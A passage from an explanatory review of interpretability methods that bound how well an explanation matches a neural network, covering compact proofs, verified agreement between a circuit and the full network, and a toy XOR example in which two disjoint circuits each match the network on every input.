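| Also uses what each part does | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplifies the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The models' true accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but the accuracy that could be proved fell sharply while the number of unexplained dimensions dropped from about a billion to about 4,000. These dimensions measure the range of functions that a proof has to consider, so they are not comparable with ELUDE's ranks. Gross and colleagues found that explanations closer to the model's real mechanism gave tighter bounds, so the bound can be used to test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, whatever method produced the explanation.

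The method is hard to apply to larger models mainly because small unexplained errors accumulate. A proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, even if they mostly cancel out in practice, so the guarantee can quickly become useless. The method also needs a formal description of the inputs and of correct behaviour. Both are easy to write when the input is four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a set like all photographs of kitchens.

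Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the need to define a kitchen by comparing a circuit directly with the full network. For every input z within a set distance of the chosen examples, they prove that

‖circuit's scores − network's scores‖ ≤ δ

One method joins the circuit and the network into a larger network with a shared input, then uses a verification program to prove that no score differs between the two by more than δ. The labels must therefore match wherever the network's top score leads by more than 2δ. On the image classifiers tested, circuits chosen by ordinary sampling could stop agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input. The proof rules this out near the chosen examples, but it does not extend to a new kind of photograph.

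Even a proof that an explanation matches a model on every input can leave open why the model gives those outputs. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, that combines six components by XOR and always outputs x₂. One circuit contains a single component, which copies x₂. Another contains two components, one that copies x₁ and one that computes the XOR of x₁ and x₂. Combining their outputs by XOR cancels x₁ and leaves x₂. The two circuits share no components, yet each matches the network on every input.
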